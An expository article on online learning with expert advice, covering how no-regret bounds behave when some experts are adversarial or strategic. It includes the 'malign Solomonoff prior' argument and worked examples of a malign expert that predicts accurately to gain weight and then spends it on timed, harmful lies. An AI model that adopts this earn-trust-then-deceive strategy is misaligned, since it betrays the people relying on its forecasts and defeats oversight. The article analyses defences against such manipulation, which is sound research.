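# What No-Regret Guarantees Promise When Some Experts Are Adversarial

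## Prediction with a pool of experts

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in learning theory in which a learner forecasts a sequence of outcomes one at a time. Before each forecast, the learner receives predictions from a pool of experts. An expert can be a person, a weather model, a computer program or a statistical hypothesis, because the theory uses only its predictions. The learner does not know in advance which experts are good. It aims to do almost as well over the whole sequence as the expert that turns out to have done best, and it can do so without assuming anything about where the outcomes come from.

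The problem took its present form in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, Volodya Vovk and others. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the field's standard textbook, traces many of the ideas to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s. Much the same mathematics appears in data compression and investment.

The guarantee doesn't assume anything about the experts either, so it might also protect a learner when some of them are trying to mislead it. How much protection it gives depends on exactly what it measures.

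### Losses, weights and regret

Let N be the number of experts and T the number of rounds. Every round has the same four steps:

1. Each expert announces a prediction.
2. The learner, which now has all N predictions, announces its own.
3. The outcome appears.
4. A fixed loss function scores the learner and every expert.

The *loss* is the score of one prediction, and lower is better. If a forecaster predicts a 0.7 chance of rain and it rains, the absolute loss is 0.3, the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

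Most learners in this literature keep a weight wᵢ for each expert i and predict with the weighted average of the advice. *Multiplicative weights* is the family of algorithms in which the learner multiplies wᵢ by e^(−ηℓ) whenever expert i has a loss of ℓ. The learning rate η sets how much a given loss reduces the weight. When predictions are either right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1, and each mistake multiplies the weight by the penalty factor β = e^(−η), a number between 0 and 1. With β = ½, an expert that has made three more mistakes than another has an eighth of the other's weight, if the two started with equal weights. As long as losses are finite, no weight reaches zero, so an expert with a low weight can regain its share of the total if the others later do worse.

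A small example illustrates the remaining terms. Three forecasters each give the chance of rain on five days. A is good but a little cautious, B gives 50% every day, and C is sharper than A for four days and badly wrong on the fifth.

| Day | Weather | A | B | C | C's weight before the day | Learner's forecast | Learner's log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 80% | 50% | 90% | 33% | 73% | 0.447 |
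| 2 | dry | 20% | 50% | 10% | 41% | 23% | 0.372 |
| 3 | rain | 80% | 50% | 90% | 48% | 80% | 0.316 |
| 4 | dry | 20% | 50% | 10% | 53% | 17% | 0.276 |
| 5 | rain | 80% | 50% | 10% | 58% | 38% | 1.410 |
| Total log loss (bits) | | 1.610 | 5.000 | 3.930 | | | 2.821 |

The score here is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A forecaster who gave 80% to the truth loses 0.322 bits, one who gave it 50% loses 1 bit, and C, who gave it 10% on day five, loses 3.322 bits. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) explain in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* that the log loss equals the length of the code that a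 compressor built on those probabilities would need for the data, so a forecaster's excess loss is also the excess size of the compressed file.

The learner in the table is Bayesian. It treats each expert as a *hypothesis* about the weather and starts with a *prior weight* of one third on each. After each day it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that day's weather, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The results are the *posterior weights*, and the *Bayesian mixture* is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. This is multiplicative weights again, because with log loss in nats and η = 1, the factor e^(−ηℓ) is the probability that the expert gave to the actual weather. C's weight climbs from 33% to 58% over four good days and drops to 15% after the fifth, when A's rises to 77%.

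*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight, which is the usual *comparator*. Here the comparator is A, and the regret is 2.821 − 1.610 = 1.211 bits. After day four it would have been C, whose total was then 0.608 bits against A's 1.288. Following C for four days and A on the fifth would have lost only 0.930 bits, but ordinary regret does not compare the learner with strategies that switch experts.

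A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, whatever the outcomes and the advice. Despite the name, total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T. For losses between 0 and 1 that are convex in the prediction, such as absolute loss, a well-tuned version of multiplicative weights has a regret of at most about 186 after 10,000 rounds with 1,000 experts, which is less than 0.02 per round. With log loss and equal prior weights, the limit does not depend on T. It is the logarithm of the number of experts, N, or 1.585 bits for a pool of three. The next section gives the short proof in full. Both limits compare the learner with the best expert in the pool, so if every expert is poor, a no-regret learner may do nearly as badly as the best of them.

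Many recent papers simplify the set-up further. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026), for instance, omits predictions entirely. The learner assigns probabilities to the experts, then sees an arbitrary loss for each expert and incurs the average of these losses, weighted by the probabilities. Because each expert is represented only by its losses, the set-up does not distinguish an expert that errs by accident from one that errs on purpose.

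### What "adversarial" can mean

In this literature, the word "adversarial" usually doesn't refer to dishonest experts. In the textbook case, an adversary outside the pool picks the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, make no assumption about how the sequence of bits arises, so their results hold even if an adversary chooses it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also let the "environment" choose the experts' advice. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this to allow experts that change during the game. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, describe the setting as a zero-sum game between forecaster and adversary, with regret as the payoff. In the stochastic setting, by contrast, each round's losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and smaller regret is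 possible.

Another kind of adversary alters the experts' reported losses rather than the outcomes. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) assume that the true losses are random and that the adversary sees them before passing altered ones to the learner. The learner incurs the true loss but updates its weights using the altered losses. Their example is a recommendation system in which some malicious users give misleading feedback, while the operator cares only about serving everyone else well. The adversary has a total budget, and each round uses up an amount equal to the largest change it makes to any expert's loss. Amir and colleagues prove that a form of multiplicative weights can keep regret to a constant plus a multiple of that budget, however many rounds are played. Some added loss from corruption is unavoidable. If one expert is perfect and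 another always wrong, but the adversary makes their losses look identical for the first hundred rounds, the learner can do no better than guess between them and lose about fifty.

Papers on corruption differ in which losses they use to evaluate the learner. Amir and colleagues use the true losses, whereas *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2022) measures regret on the perturbed data. A guarantee on the perturbed data by itself implies little about the loss people suffer, because someone has already falsified that data.

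The adversary can also be one of the experts. In the mild version, experts want influence. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) split the first step of each round in two, so that an expert forms a belief and then reports a prediction that may differ from it. Their motivating example is pollsters whose future business depends on published ratings, and they also mention weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public hates surprise showers. The scoring itself can cause misreporting. Suppose an expert believes the chance of rain is 49%, and its weight shrinks in proportion to its absolute loss. Reporting 49% gives an expected loss of 0.4998, while reporting zero gives 0.49, so an expert who wants weight reports zero.

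A learner can then have low regret against the reports while the experts' real knowledge goes unused. For this reason, Roughgarden and Schrijvers call guarantees about reported losses "not immediately meaningful." Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, therefore treat low regret and truthful reporting as two goals and look for algorithms that achieve both. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that when experts report truthfully, the guarantee covers the expert with the best beliefs, even though the learner never observes those beliefs directly.

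Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, study a harsher version with two experts, one of them malicious. The honest expert is right with a fixed probability. The malicious expert knows each outcome in advance and chooses each round whether to tell the truth or lie, aiming to maximize the learner's total loss. Bayraktar and colleagues study the same model.

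The regret bound of a well-tuned learner holds even when some experts lie, because it holds for any advice the environment might choose, including whatever a liar would give. Etesami and colleagues remark that the conventional problem assumes honest experts. That fairly describes how people talk about the problem, but the theorems don't need the assumption. Honesty does affect how useful the bound is to the people who use the forecasts.

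From here on, we consider experts with aims of their own, which need not be to gain weight or to increase the learner's loss. An expert might want whoever reads the forecast to make a particular decision, and value its weight only as a means to that end.

### A pool of all programs

Much of the worry about such experts began with a method of induction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which in effect treats every computer program as an expert. In Hutter's account (*Universal Learning Theory*, 2011), a program is a hypothesis that the data will match its output, and its prior weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights are called the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. The learner discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts according to the weight of those that remain. Its total log loss is at most the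 length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, so if 1,000 bits of code suffice, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits, even if the sequence never ends. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) instead defines the method as a Bayesian mixture over hypotheses that give probabilities, and Hutter notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. No computer can run either version exactly, but theorists use them as the ideal case of a learner that assumes almost nothing beyond *realizability*, the condition that the true hypothesis is in the pool with positive weight.

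Mark Xu's forum essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a pool of all programs may include some that try to manipulate the people using it. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain beings with preferences. Such beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on the universal prior and try to steer its predictions. Xu describes their strategy as "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence". A *malign hypothesis* predicts well in order to keep its weight, and gives harmful false predictions when that serves its aims. This definition applies to any Bayesian pool, large or small. Another forum post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a use that would give such a hypothesis a reason to mislead. People ask the learner to predict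 what a person will write after a year of thought in a sealed room, and the prediction influences what those people do. Whether malign programs would hold much of the weight in a pool of all programs is disputed.

Suppose one of the N experts is *honest*, meaning that it reports its best prediction and does not aim to influence anyone, and is also good, with a small total loss over the T rounds. A no-regret learner's average loss is then also small once T is large, whatever the other N − 1 experts do. In the table, A can stand for the honest expert. The learner finished 1.211 bits behind A, within the limit of 1.585, but on day five it gave rain a 38% chance when A had given 80%, and it rained. The limit on the five-day total does not help a farmer who left hay in the field because of that one forecast. If one expert in the pool is honest and good, and the learner's total loss stays within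 the regret bound of that expert's, what harm can the others still do?

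## Why the regret bound holds whatever the other experts want

The proofs of no-regret bounds share one idea. The learner gives each expert a weight. When it predicts badly, experts with much of the total weight must have supported that prediction, and the update shrinks their weights. But the total can never fall below any single expert's weight, and a good expert's weight shrinks slowly, so the learner can't predict badly very often. One particular line of each proof makes the other experts' motives irrelevant.

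### One perfect expert

Suppose that every prediction is either right or wrong, and that one of the N experts never errs. The *halving algorithm* permanently discards each expert at its first mistake and predicts with the majority of those that remain. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, note that Barzdin and Freivalds had studied this kind of scheme two decades earlier.

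Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong and are removed. After m mistakes, at most N/2^m experts remain. The perfect expert is always among them, so N/2^m is at least 1, and m is at most log₂ N. For 1,000 experts, log₂ N is 9.97, so the majority makes at most 9 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The step "at least half of them leave" holds whatever the experts' motives, because an expert that lies leaves the pool just as an ignorant one does. Suppose the other 999 experts are hostile and coordinate perfectly, and that ties go against the learner. They can cause the first mistake if 500 of them lie together, the second if 250 lie, and the next seven with 125, 63, 31, 16, 8, 4 and 2 liars. All 999 have then left the pool after causing nine mistakes. A tenth mistake would require a pool of at least 1,024 experts. The hostile experts can, however,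 choose the rounds in which the nine mistakes occur.

The majority vote matters because a learner that instead follows one expert with no past mistakes, switching only when that expert errs, can make many mistakes. Wu and colleagues construct a pool in which every expert except the perfect one is wrong on exactly one day, a different day for each, and the learner happens to be following that expert on that day. With 1,000 experts, the learner makes 999 mistakes. Under halving, a lone liar loses the vote as long as at least three experts remain.

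Halving is weak because it requires the honest expert to be perfect. If that expert errs once, the algorithm discards it, and the only one left may be a hostile expert that has not yet lied. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that if every expert errs at some point, the algorithm eventually discards them all. They remedy this with a form of multiplicative weights.

### No perfect expert

Shrinking the weights is not enough by itself. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes a learner that must pick one of two experts each round by a fixed rule. An adversary who knows the rule gives a loss of 1 to the expert the learner picks and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while the better expert has lost at most T/2. The learner can avoid this by averaging the experts' advice or by picking at random. This section starts with averaging because its bound holds with certainty.

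Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and be *convex*, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the predictions' losses. Each of the N experts starts with weight 1, and a loss of ℓ multiplies its weight by e^(−ηℓ). Let W be the total weight, which starts at N, and let pᵢ be expert i's share of it. Wu and colleagues set out the proof in five steps.

1. In one round, the total weight changes by the factor Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities with a limited range, shows that the logarithm of this factor is at most −η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8.
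2. Because the loss is convex, the learner's own loss is at most Σ pᵢℓᵢ. So in each round, ln W changes by at most −η times the learner's loss, plus η²/8.
3. Add up all T rounds. If the learner's total loss is L, the final value of ln W is at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8.
4. Pick any expert k, with total loss Lₖ. Its final weight is e^(−ηLₖ). No weight is negative, so the total is at least this one weight, and the final value of ln W is at least −ηLₖ.
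5. Put steps 3 and 4 together and divide by η. The regret L − Lₖ is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N/2). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and each term is about 93, which gives the limit of 186 from the first section.

The other experts appear in the first three steps of the proof, but those inequalities hold for any losses between 0 and 1. Step 4 drops their N − 1 terms, which is valid because the terms are not negative. The bound is therefore still 186 even if the hostile experts know the algorithm, remember everything and change tactics every round. A lie moves the forecast only in proportion to the liar's share of the weight, and a lie that raises the liar's loss above the average reduces that share.

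Honest experts beyond the first lower the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth show that when k experts in the pool are all good, the logarithm of N/k replaces the logarithm of N. Step 4 then keeps k weights instead of one. If half of the 1,000 experts are honest and equally good, and the learner tunes η for this, the bound falls from 186 to 59. An attacker who expands the pool to a million experts, with only one good expert among them, raises the bound only to 263.

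Tuning η requires knowing T and the range of the losses in advance. If the learner doesn't know T, it can lower η as the game goes on. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for the rate √(4 ln N/t) in round t, which again gives 263 for 1,000 experts. If η instead stays fixed however long the game lasts, the term ηT/8 grows in proportion to T, and a strategic expert can exploit this, as a later section describes. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses with a larger maximum, and after retuning, the bound grows in proportion to that maximum. If the loss in a single round can be as high as 100 instead of 1, the bound is 18,600.

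### The Bayesian mixture

Log loss has no maximum, so the proof above does not apply to it. The proof for a Bayesian mixture is shorter. The product of the probabilities that a forecaster gives to each day's outcome is the probability that it gave to the whole sequence, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Let μ be the true hypothesis and w its prior weight. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is the sum, over all hypotheses, of prior weight times the probability that the hypothesis gives to x. No term in the sum is negative. Keep only the term for μ:

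mixture(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss is at most that of μ plus ln(1/w). With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats for any sequence of any length.

The inequality, called *dominance*, doesn't depend on the motives of the other hypotheses or on anything else about them. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, makes no assumption about the structure of the hypotheses. The inequality doesn't require μ to be true either, and it holds for any hypothesis in the pool, with that hypothesis's own weight. If the truth is missing but the pool contains a close approximation, Hutter shows that the expected excess over the truth is at most ln(1/w), where w is the approximation's weight, plus a constant that measures how far the approximation is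 from the truth.

When the outcomes are drawn at random from μ, realizability also limits the mixture's error. Hutter proves that the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is then at most ln(1/w), the same bound as for the regret. For a rain forecaster with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, this means the expected number of days on which the mixture's chance of rain is more than 50 percentage points from the true chance is at most 13.8, even if the forecasts go on forever.

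### The error budget

The same inequality holds from any later round. After some data have arrived, the mixture gives every continuation at least the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, multiplied by the true hypothesis's current posterior weight. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) concludes that the mixture's future log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that weight. This maximum future excess is the *error budget*.

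Bayes' rule multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the probability the mixture gave. So whatever the mixture loses in excess of the true hypothesis is subtracted exactly from the budget. In the rain table of the first section, suppose A is the true hypothesis. The budget starts at 1.585 bits. The first four days use only 0.123 bits, because C and A both predict well. The fifth day uses 1.088 bits, which leaves 0.374 bits in the budget and A with 77% of the weight.

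The mixture can use up most of its budget early. Chernov and colleagues consider a learner with the universal prior that sees the same complicated picture, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour, over and over. If the picture can't be compressed, the budget starts at about 6.3 million bits, and the learner uses nearly all of it on the first picture. After that, it predicts the repeats almost without error.

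Time alone doesn't reduce the budget either. If all hypotheses with appreciable weight make the same forecasts for a thousand days, Bayes' rule leaves their weights, and so the budget, unchanged. Chernov and colleagues give another example, a sequence with a long run of zeros followed by ones forever. During the run, the true program and the program "always zero" predict equally well, so a learner with the universal prior can't distinguish them and gives the switch a low probability when it comes.

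In a single round, dominance implies that the mixture's probability for any event is at least the true hypothesis's probability times that hypothesis's current weight. The table uses an event to which the true hypothesis assigns 99% probability.

| Weight of the true hypothesis | Error budget (nats) | Least probability the mixture can give the event |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 49.5% |
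| 10% | 2.30 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.099% |

Read from right to left, the table shows when the mixture can confidently deny a truth. If the mixture gives 1% to an event that the true hypothesis gives 99%, the true hypothesis has at most 1/99 of the weight. When the event then happens, that weight grows by a factor of 99. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture can make one such mistake, which raises the weight to 9.9%. The mixture can't make a second unless the weight first falls back to 1/99 or less.

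The budget sometimes grows, because the weight on the true hypothesis can fall. Suppose a coin is fair, and the mixture starts with equal weights on "fair" and "90% heads". Five heads in a row, which happens one time in 32, cut the weight on "fair" from 50% to 5% and raise the budget from 0.69 to 2.99 nats. Chernov and colleagues describe such a past as not typical of the true hypothesis, and show that future error grows without limit on some specially constructed sequences.

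However, the other hypotheses' predictions can't make such luck likely. If outcomes follow the true hypothesis, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the truth's behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and never goes into debt has at most one chance in ten of ever reaching 10. So the weight of the truth has at most one chance in ten of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, whatever the rest of the pool predicts. If the truth is deterministic, the ratio never exceeds 1, so the budget never grows, and each round in which the mixture gives the actual outcome less than 50% uses more than one bit. With 1,000 equal hypotheses there can be at most nine such rounds, the same number as for halving.

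### What the bounds leave open

Step 4 of the multiplicative-weights proof works for any expert k, so the learner's total loss exceeds that of any expert, honest or malign, by at most 186. If a malign expert has the lowest total loss, it is the comparator, and a learner that copied all of its forecasts, including the harmful ones, would have zero regret. The theorem still limits how much worse than the honest expert such a learner can do in total, but it does not guarantee that the learner ends up following the honest expert.

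The proof also doesn't limit the damage in any given round. The learner may follow hostile advice completely today and still finish within the bound. Over 10,000 daily forecasts, or about 27 years, a regret of 186 allows six months of completely wrong forecasts on days when the honest expert was completely right, and those days may be evenly spread or consecutive. For the universal prior, Chernov and colleagues remark that the pool is too broad to say anything useful about accuracy at a particular moment, which is why the theory works with totals. Total loss also counts a wrong forecast on a low-stakes day the same as one on a high-stakes day, a problem covered in a later section.

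The Bayesian floor is the one result here that applies to a single round. It is only as strong as the current weight of the true hypothesis, and the learner usually can't tell what that weight is because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

### Expected regret and unlucky runs

The multiplicative-weights bound for averaged advice and the log-loss bound for the mixture hold on every sequence. Other bounds hold only *in expectation*, meaning on average over something random, so they allow a small chance of a much worse result. A bound *with high probability* limits how bad the result can be in all but a fraction δ of cases.

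A learner that can't average the advice can instead follow one expert per round, drawn at random with probability equal to that expert's share of the weight. Its expected regret is still at most 186. Orabona stresses that the adversary must fix each round's losses before it knows that round's draw, though it may know all earlier draws. By Azuma's inequality, which Wu and colleagues also list as a standard tool, the extra loss from unlucky draws is at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) except with probability δ. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 152 when δ is one in a hundred and 263 when δ is one in a million, so the total regret is at most 338 or 449, respectively.

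When the outcomes are random, an unlucky run can be far worse than the average. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003) said that high-probability bounds on actual loss "would be interesting". *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) gives such bounds for *universal prediction*, where the learner does not know the distribution that produces the outcomes. Regret here is the average loss per round beyond that of a predictor who knows the distribution. Earlier work had shown that the expected regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Frey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order 1/√(Tδ). Under this bound, making δ a hundred times smaller at the same level of regret takes a hundred times as many rounds.

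They also prove that, without further assumptions, no bound of the same form can have a better dependence on δ. Their example has three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. The forecaster believes that the rounds are independent and that 1 is the most likely outcome, so it always predicts 1. In fact, if the first outcome is 0, which is rare, every later outcome is 2. Otherwise the forecaster's beliefs are correct. If the rare case has a probability of 1%, the regret is zero in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run the forecaster is wrong in every round after the first. The expected regret is about 0.01 per round, which seems small despite the errors in that run.

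The forecaster in the example keeps predicting 1 even after a thousand 2s in a row, because its model doesn't include the truth. A Bayesian mixture that gives the truth a weight of w is better protected against a malign hypothesis that behaves well in nearly all runs but could ruin the rest, because dominance holds on rare sequences as well as common ones.

The *squared Hellinger distance* between two forecasts is the sum over outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ) over all rounds. The proof tracks the square root of the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the true probability. In each round, the expected value of this square root falls by a fraction equal to half the squared distance,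 while dominance keeps the ratio itself at or above w.

For the rain forecaster with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, this means a 99% chance that the mixture is more than 50 points from the true chance of rain on at most 60 days. The expected count of 13.8 alone would give a limit of 1,380 days at the same confidence. Reducing the chance of exceeding the limit to one in a million raises it to 128 days. So if the pool contains the truth, hostile hypotheses cannot make very bad runs much more likely through their predictions. They affect the limit only by taking prior weight from the truth.

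## How an expert can earn weight by accuracy and spend it on harm

Malign experts have little room to gain weight when the pool contains the truth, but in practice an honest expert's model is rarely exactly true. If an honest forecaster uses a coarse weather model, someone with a better model can predict more accurately, and that person may want to mislead. A malign expert that is more accurate than the honest one gains weight relative to it over repeated rounds. It can later make false predictions when they serve its aims, losing the weight it gained.

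### A lead of 170 bits

A learner predicts with the Bayesian mixture of two experts, one honest and one malign, with equal prior weights. In each round, the honest expert assigns probability 0.8 to the outcome that occurs, and the malign expert assigns it 0.9. The malign expert's log loss is therefore lower by log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.17 bits per round. The difference is hardly noticeable at first, but after 1,000 rounds the malign expert leads by 170 bits, the honest expert's share of the weight is about 2^−170, and the mixture's forecasts are practically identical to the malign expert's.

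The malign expert then lies in ten rounds of its choice, giving the true outcome a probability of 2^−17, or about one in 131,000. Each lie has a log loss of 17 bits, while the honest expert loses 0.3 bits in the same round.

| Log loss (bits) | Honest expert | Malign expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accurate rounds | 321.9 | 152.0 | 153.0 |
| Ten lies | 3.2 | 170.0 | 169.8 |
| Total | 325.1 | 322.0 | 322.8 |

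The bound allows the learner to finish one bit behind the honest expert, but the learner finishes 2.3 bits ahead, despite ten forecasts that gave almost no chance to what then happened. The malign expert still has 90% of the weight. Its accuracy adds 0.17 bits a round to the error budget, measured here against the honest expert, and its lies reduce it.

Lies this extreme are a poor use of the expert's lead. People who act on forecasts usually have a threshold, such as leaving the hay out if the chance of rain is below 10%, and a milder lie can push the forecast across it while losing the expert less weight.

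| Chance the lie gives the truth | Lead lost per lie (bits) | Lies that 170 bits pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 56 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 17 |
| 2^−17 | 16.7 | 10 |
| One in a billion | 29.6 | 5 |

The malign expert can also regain its lead. About 37 accurate rounds make up for another lie at 1%, so it can lie once every 40 rounds indefinitely without falling behind. The number of harmful forecasts then grows in proportion to the length of the game, while the limit on regret against the honest expert stays at one bit.

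Log loss penalizes confident lies heavily, but absolute loss is more lenient. Under absolute loss, the malign expert in this example gains 0.1 on the honest one in each accurate round and falls back only 0.8 with a completely wrong forecast. After 1,000 accurate rounds, it would take 125 completely wrong forecasts to erase its lead, although its share of the weight would shrink with each one. The next section covers how the best timing for an expert's lies depends on the algorithm.

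The malign expert needed real knowledge to get its lead, and the learner's users benefited from that knowledge for 1,000 rounds. An expert's *net damage* is the harm it does minus the improvement it contributes, both measured in loss. The regret bound limits net damage but not the harm itself. If each bit of log loss hurts the users equally in every round, they have no reason to complain about the exchange. But the malign expert chooses when to lie, so it can pick the rounds in which a bit of loss hurts them most.

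### Influence limits

Recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like, face a commercial form of this problem. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people could pay for high ratings on the article site Digg. Their remedy, the *influence limiter*, records what each rater has contributed.

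The algorithm predicts how much one target user will like an item. Raters rate the item one after another, and each rating changes the prediction. Once the target rates the item, the algorithm raises each rater's balance by the amount their change reduced the error, or lowers it by the amount their change increased the error. Each new rater starts with a small balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. Before each new item, the algorithm scales down each rater's influence so that their rating can't increase the error by more than their balance.

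If errors range from 0 to 1, one simple way to limit a rater's damage to its balance is to let a rater with a balance of 0.05 move the prediction only 5% of the way to where its rating would have taken it. For a convex error measure, this adds at most 0.05 to the error. No balance can go below zero, so each rater does at most c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n identities does at most c. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the raters are honest.

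This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers, because they start with the same small balance. Suppose that c is 1, n is 1,000, and a genuine rater would cut the error by 0.1 per item at full influence. If the benefit is proportional to influence, each item increases the rater's balance by 10%. The rater then needs 73 items to grow from 0.001 to full influence, and the system misses a total error reduction of about 6.2 in the meantime. If the system must withstand a million identities instead of 1,000, the rater needs 145 items and the missed reduction rises to about 13.5. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that no (n, c)-robust system can improve on this order in the worst case.

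The limiter doesn't prevent the attack in the 170-bit example, because a rater who has rated honestly for a year can use the whole balance on one product. Resnick and Sami say explicitly that they limit "net damage rather than prevent damage on any single item". Their reason is that voting schemes with a fixed cap on each participant's influence also cap what a well-informed participant can contribute, whereas a growing balance lets good raters count for more. They also argue that attackers have no incentive to attack once damage is limited. This is convincing for an attacker who wants the recommendations to be bad in general, but much less so for a seller who cares about one product and can earn the influence to promote it by rating everyone else's honestly.

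Resnick and Sami point out a further gap in the limiter, which penalizes a rater only for the immediate change in the prediction. Recommenders typically combine ratings by a known formula, so an attacker can submit a rating that has little immediate effect but makes the prediction worse once later ratings arrive.

Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, allow for such attacks. Their attacker can insert data at any point, using everything already revealed, even if only to build a reputation. Each participant has a budget and in effect bets on its own reports, staking amounts in proportion to its current budget. The payoff is the improvement in log score that the report produces. Small starting budgets limit attackers, while honest participants' budgets grow exponentially in expectation. For the case where the true parameter becomes known after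 each item, they prove a bound, again on total regret, compared with an algorithm that knew from the start who was honest.

Their scheme does stop an expert from keeping influence just by copying. When all experts predict at once, an expert that manages to copy the honest expert's forecasts can keep up with it in weight. If experts instead report one at a time and get credit only for the improvement each report makes, repeating an earlier report gets no credit.

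### When the learner can't tell whose feedback to trust

The influence limiter measures accuracy against the target user's own ratings. A marketplace or ride-hailing service instead relies on feedback from many users, some of whom may be dishonest. Paul Christiano, whose argument about malign programs appeared in the first section, addresses this problem in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016). His system works even if a large majority of the users are malicious.

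*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014, preprint) models interactions among U users over T rounds. In each round, two users meet by chance or circumstance and may interact or decline. If they interact, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ. In the leading example, one user does another a favour. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average, but the actual gain is either zero or large. When a receiver reports no benefit, other users can't tell whether the giver was unlucky, the giver never did the favour, or the receiver is lying.

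The benchmark for a group of honest users is the total payoff they would have had by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else. Christiano proves that the group's expected payoff falls short of this by at most a constant times ρ(UT²)^(1/3). One of three conditions must hold:

- users can pay each other
- only one side has anything at stake, as with viewers and films
- the two sides of any interaction between honest users expect equal payoffs.

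With k = T/U rounds per user, each dishonest user adds at most an amount of order ρk^(2/3) to the group's shortfall. If a fraction α of all users are honest, the shortfall per honest user is of order ρk^(2/3)/α, regardless of the community's size. Halving the average shortfall per interaction takes eight times as many interactions, and Christiano's lower bound shows that no protocol can guarantee halving it with fewer than about four times as many.

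The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group whose members follow the protocol. Nobody has to decide who is honest, and the guarantee protects two groups of film-goers with opposite tastes from each other's ratings. In the proof, a central planner keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users, starting at 1, and runs a no-regret learning algorithm over possible changes to these probabilities. One such change raises the probabilities within a group and lowers those between members and outsiders. If the group were doing much worse than it would on its own, this change would bring a large gain. The algorithm's regret bound rules out large gains from any such change, so no group can do much worse than it would on its own.

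Because the benchmark is a total, a dishonest merchant can still serve a group well for a year and then cheat it out of the value of that year's service. The preprint also acknowledges that its bound would require tens of thousands of interactions per user in the favour example, and that honest users can gain by understating their payoffs.

Christiano (2016) also applied the idea to expert advice in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, and claimed the first robust algorithm for many users who share their experience of the same experts. Christiano's doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), develops the theory further. In this setting, users may lie about their losses, and an expert is a rule for choosing, say, which merchant to recommend. A merchant who pays for good reviews can keep a standard learner's reported loss low while honest users suffer,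 so Christiano measures regret only over the honest users' rounds.

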